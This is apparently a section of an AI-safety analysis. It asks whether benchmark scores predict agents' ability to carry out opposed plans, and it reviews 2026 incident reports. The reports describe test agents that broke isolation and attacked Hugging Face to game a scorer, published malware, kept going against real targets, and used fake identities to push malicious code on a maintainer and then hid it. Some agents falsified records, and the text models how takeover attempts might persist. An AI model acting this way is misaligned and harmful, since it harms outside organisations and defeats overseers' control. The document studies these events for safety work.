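A plan that faces opposition would usually combine several kinds of work, as a hostile bid combines law, finance, negotiation and publicity. This makes it more like RLI's mixture than METR's suite. An evaluator who knew only that a plan would take skilled people 200 hours, or cost $30,000, would have little basis for judging whether an agent could complete even the unopposed parts. Length alone therefore doesn't show that a long plan is safely out of reach or that a short one is within reach.

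### How far money goes

Fixed prices and times also ignore what the agent spends. Many agents do better with more computing, so a single score depends on where the evaluator stops. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed an *expenditure horizon*, which compares the returns on spending for agents and people. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is a person's, the expenditure horizon is

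sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

which means the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person. Below it, an agent is usually the better purchase. Above it, the person is.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors had reduced the time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under two. To estimate how much human labor further progress takes, METR asked two of the most active contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken them around 140 hours for a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model estimated the effort behind every improvement, which came to 10 hours per 1%. METR raised that to 16 because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own figures. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

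METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to speed up a version that trained in 85.56 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. With that amount, it gained about 1.3%, the same as people would be expected to gain. With $10,000, people would gain 4%, while Opus 4.8 finished with about 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements.

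The figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400, which is more than METR planned to spend on a run. METR considers the order of the models more reliable than the amounts, although in the $1,000 case GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead.

The measured speed also overstates the value of the agents' gains. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish, as too closely fitted to this one test. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. One human contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing. More spending lets an agent make more attempts, but it may not lead to different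 kinds of ideas.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may do much better. If a model beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure has no finite value. METR's survey of capability measures, published the same month, recommends no single replacement but notes that the ratio of human to agent cost for a fixed result would still work (METR 2026).

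Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, found a different pattern in METR's ordinary task data. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones didn't cost more relative to human labour, and capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons. The two findings are compatible because a program needs no further spending once it works, while it's always possible to spend more on improving the solution to an optimisation problem. The cost of doing better therefore appears only in optimisation problems. A contested plan seems closer to an optimisation problem, because a bidder can nearly always spend more and the board can respond by spending more too. NanoGPT doesn't test that response, since the record times don't improve in reaction to the agent's progress.

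### The four features compared

The table compares these measures with METR's time horizon on the four features of an adversarial open-world plan.

| Measure | Underspecified goal | Hidden facts | Irreversible steps | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Slight: a program decides | Some tasks require a search | Very few | None that acts |
| RLI | Partial: full brief, but quality is a matter of judgment | Few: the agent gets the necessary files | None before delivery | None |
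| GDPval | Partial: full prompt, but experts compare quality | Few: files supplied, some web research | None before delivery | None |
| APEX-Agents | Slight: a list of required facts decides | Many files, some irrelevant | None before delivery | None |
| SWE-Lancer | Partial: a client describes the job | Mostly in the code | None before delivery | None |
| GDPx | Partial: assigned task, context missing | Up to thousands of files | Unclear | None reported |
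| Expenditure horizon (NanoGPT) | None: one number to reduce | Which changes will help | None: the agent can undo any change | None |

Nearly all the improvements over METR's suite are in the first two columns. RLI's judges can penalise an ugly design that satisfies every written instruction, and GDPx requires agents to look for what they need. The other two columns, which hardly change, cover the features that most distinguish a takeover from a demanding job.

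Brand and Burnham call RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents "one-shot" because the agent gets a single prompt and submits once, with no conversation in between. In that way they are harder than ordinary freelancing, where a client can answer questions and ask for changes. But they aren't one-shot plans in the sense used here, because an agent can discard a draft and start again until it submits. On RLI, the second agent criticizes its work and so encourages it to do this. Rejection also ends the job without further damage.

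The client also wants the agent to succeed and has supplied the files it needs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with the client or work in a team. Among ordinary jobs, these would have come closest to testing how an agent copes with other people's intentions. Vending-Bench measures earnings among rivals and dishonest suppliers, but in a simulation. The work recorded at AI companies involves real colleagues but no opponents.

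Money can be a misleading unit for adversarial, open-world plans even when it is the right one for a business. METR's survey describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. On GDPx, Gemini 4 Carbon costs $16.29 per task, or about $149 per success, while Opus 5.5 costs $51.41 per task, or about $428 per success. A company that can recognise and discard failures should therefore prefer Carbon. But someone with a single attempt would gain almost nothing from Carbon's lower price and more from Opus 5.5's slightly higher success rate.

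Reliability has the same effect on value. METR's survey notes that raising an automation rate from 95% to 100% can matter far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. METR's January post suggests that some jobs are worth automating only above 98%. Economic measures could account for this by including what failure at each task would cost as well as what success would earn, but none of the benchmarks here does so.

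### Broad competence as a proxy

Someone could accept all this and still argue that broad economic competence is the best available proxy for the ability to carry out a plan that others oppose. Taking power from people who resist would probably involve a lot of ordinary work, including writing, buying, research and organising. An agent that can't produce an acceptable floor plan or find a figure in a data room lacks some of the competence that people with such plans can take for granted, and a broad benchmark would reveal this where a software horizon would not.

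*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 workplace tasks. It found that progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If abilities generally rise together, a higher score on paid work is some evidence that a model has also improved at things nobody has tested.

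However, their tasks were all text-based work that a language model could in principle attempt, and none involved trying to defeat an opponent. Broad averages can also hide sudden changes on particular targets, such as the one on AISI's hardened cyber range.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system that automated all current remote work, without narrow training on those jobs, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people use to learn new skills. Those general skills would presumably also help against an opponent. Scores of around 21% are far from that point, and the researchers add that even a system scoring 100% might do worse than people at the types of work they excluded. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems scored highly, professionals would come to manage and check AI work, and that high scores alone would not show that AI could replace them. An agent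 acting against people's wishes would have to do the planning and checking itself.

At today's scores, the proxy is least reliable as evidence that a system can't carry out an adversarial plan. Agents' failures on RLI come largely from visual and audio work, in which they can't properly inspect what they have made. A system could fail most of those projects and still be better than experts at persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, or at finding weaknesses in networks. Carlsmith's account of dangerous systems requires superiority only at some tasks that bring power. An average across the economy dilutes performance on those tasks by including many that a system could avoid or pay a person to do.

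Economic benchmarks are therefore a better check than software horizons on whether an agent lacks some ordinary skill that a plan needs. Better evidence of how it would fare against resistance comes from METR's direct tests of stealth and adversary modelling, and from other researchers' tests on cyber ranges with defenders. The two approaches could be combined in GDPx's private equity deal, for example, by having a second agent play a seller who wants the fund to overpay and decides which of the 2,000 files the buyer sees and when. Running the deal with and without that seller would show how much an opponent reduces the agent's commercial performance.

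## Case reports of agents acting against real organizations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real organisations that had no part in the tests. These cases are probably the closest thing on record to an adversarial open-world plan by AI agents, because they happened on live systems and, in two of the three, people eventually resisted. They were not designed as experiments, so there are no comparison groups or repeat runs.

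### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary grader

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had tasks with no honest solution.

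*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

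The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task within hours of making contact. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents wanted the test's answers. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gave this some support, because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to such challenges and their solutions.

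The agents wanted to know because a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that an additional grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such grader, so any of them could have passed by submitting the answer. An agent couldn't safely test this, since submitting ended its run before it could see the result. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked their own tasks to send information about the scoring back to the others. Because the agents held this false belief and couldn't safely test it, hundreds of capable agents did days of unnecessary work.

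According to OpenAI, the agents' attack went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. But by July 13, when the period under investigation ended, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

It is unclear how much the defence did to stop the agents. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process but don't know the cause. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday, July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach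 a person within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, an alert led its staff to discover that agents were misusing an internal service, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they took it offline and repaired it. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had a new way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

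### Models that thought the internet was a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three organisations. The task was to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the models had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

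In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The registry removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company unknown to the model. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

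Anthropic says the models used basic techniques against weak protection, and that the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The third model's search helps explain how a weak attacker can succeed. If only one target in 5,000 is vulnerable to such techniques, a search of 9,000 targets has an 83% chance of including at least one that is. Searching widely would help little if the agent had to break into a particular organisation.

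The models differed most in what they did when they saw signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but cautions against drawing conclusions from it. If only one of three models stops, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the newest, even if newer models are no more likely to stop.

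### The maintainer who refused

Unlike the two companies, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

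In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to other people, one of whom was suspicious and opened the code in a protected environment.

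The activity lasted from July 25 to 28. AISI's security team then noticed unusual traffic, and AISI ended every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

### The three cases compared

The table applies the same questions to each case.

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's runs |
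|---|---|---|---|
| Was the goal open-ended? | No: pass a set test, though agents chose the route | No: find a hidden piece of data by any method | No: solve a set security challenge |
| Were the facts hidden? | Yes, including how the scoring worked | Yes: the instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | Yes, including how real people would react |
| Did anyone resist? | Hugging Face, after a weekend | An automatic check in one incident | A maintainer, then AISI's security team |
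| Could mistakes be undone? | Often: other agents could continue | Often: the models could try another route or target | Partly: the agent could invent a new identity |
| How long did it last? | About three days | Anthropic gives only the hour the software was public | About three days |
| What stopped it? | An unexplained mass stop, then the lock-out | One model stopped itself, and the registry removed the software; nobody stopped the other attack | The refusal, then AISI ended the runs |

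The first row shows that people set a precise final goal in every case. The agents worked out intermediate goals themselves, such as gaining a stranger's trust, but they never had to decide what would count as success, which an agent trying to take power would have to do.

The agents could also make many mistakes, which a one-shot plan would not have allowed. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents could fail without ending the attack. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts as well as the ones that worked.

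### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The reported cases show that agents can break into real organisations, and that they can deceive strangers without being told to. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that they didn't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

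Case reports can't establish a success rate, however many there are, because nobody counts the attempts that failed unnoticed or the successes that never came to light. Ten reported break-ins could come from 20 attempts if half succeed and every success becomes known, or from 10,000 attempts if 1% succeed and a tenth of the successes become known. Successes can go unnoticed, since two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.

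Anthropic and AISI report how many runs they reviewed, but dividing by those totals doesn't give a success rate. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but in most of the others the model presumably never attacked anything real. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures measure how often the models tried to overstep, under conditions that encouraged it. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others overstepped when a workable solution was available. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left for them.

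The maintainer's refusal is equally weak evidence that agents can't manipulate people. An agent that succeeds with half the maintainers it approaches would still have a 50% chance of failing with the first.

The facts of a case can also take weeks to settle. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit softened the public claim that the agents had been after answer keys. Wijk and colleagues could correct the account of the motive because they had the agents' private reasoning, which victims never see, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, though every falsification the investigators found was a small test.

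### Would the horizons have predicted this?

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face has no published horizon. Nobody has estimated how long the attack would have taken skilled people, so it can't be placed on the time-horizon scale. The 13 hours OpenAI reports are machine time, with many agents working at once.

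A horizon also describes one agent working alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents' coordination was far from perfect (one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, then went ahead), but it let them specialise and take over one another's work. Partly for this reason, an evaluator who had used an 11-hour horizon to rule out a three-day operation against a real company would have been wrong.

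The horizons fit Anthropic's incidents better, where models with good scores on hacking tasks used basic techniques on weak targets. But nobody could have used a horizon to predict the faulty network settings, or which model would stop when it realised its target was real. AISI's case depended on manipulating a stranger, which METR's software tasks don't test, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity.

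In June, METR detected an unusual amount of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a better clue than the time horizon to what happened in July, when agents attacked a company to cheat on a test. The July events also fit METR's conclusion in May that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not keep a large one running against serious opposition, although OpenAI made no serious effort to stop this rogue deployment until July 20.

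### After the alarm

The agents made nearly all their gains before any defender was working to stop them. At Hugging Face, they had a weekend before defenders began to respond, and Anthropic's models met almost no resistance. In AISI's most serious case, the plan failed when a person examined the code.

Once defenders are alert, agents risk losing their access to the network each day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents have an 80% chance of getting into a network unnoticed and a 70% chance of surviving each day after the alarm. Their chance of getting in and still being there ten days after the alarm is about 2%. A group that usually gets in could therefore almost never keep its access that long once defenders are alert.

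Some of the agents locked out of Hugging Face didn't seem to realise that anyone was opposing them. One guessed that the service was down for maintenance or overloaded, and decided to wait. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents are poor at modelling adversaries. The evidence is limited because the main coordinators had already gone and the agents had not set out to outlast a human defender. Whenever the investigators saw agents discuss falsifying their records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents that were trying to hide from people might have done better.

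There are also signs that an operation can outlast the agents that begin it. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. The agent that AISI caught had likewise changed its approach when challenged. In both cases, the developers were still supplying the computers the agents ran on, which a takeover attempt couldn't count on. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on July 20 and reported that the research model's family was shut down by July 23, but it later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

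The victims' responses were also mild. Hugging Face revoked access, rebuilt machines and informed the police. Schneier remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Agents trying to take power would have to keep operating despite the response to such a crisis, which none of these agents faced.
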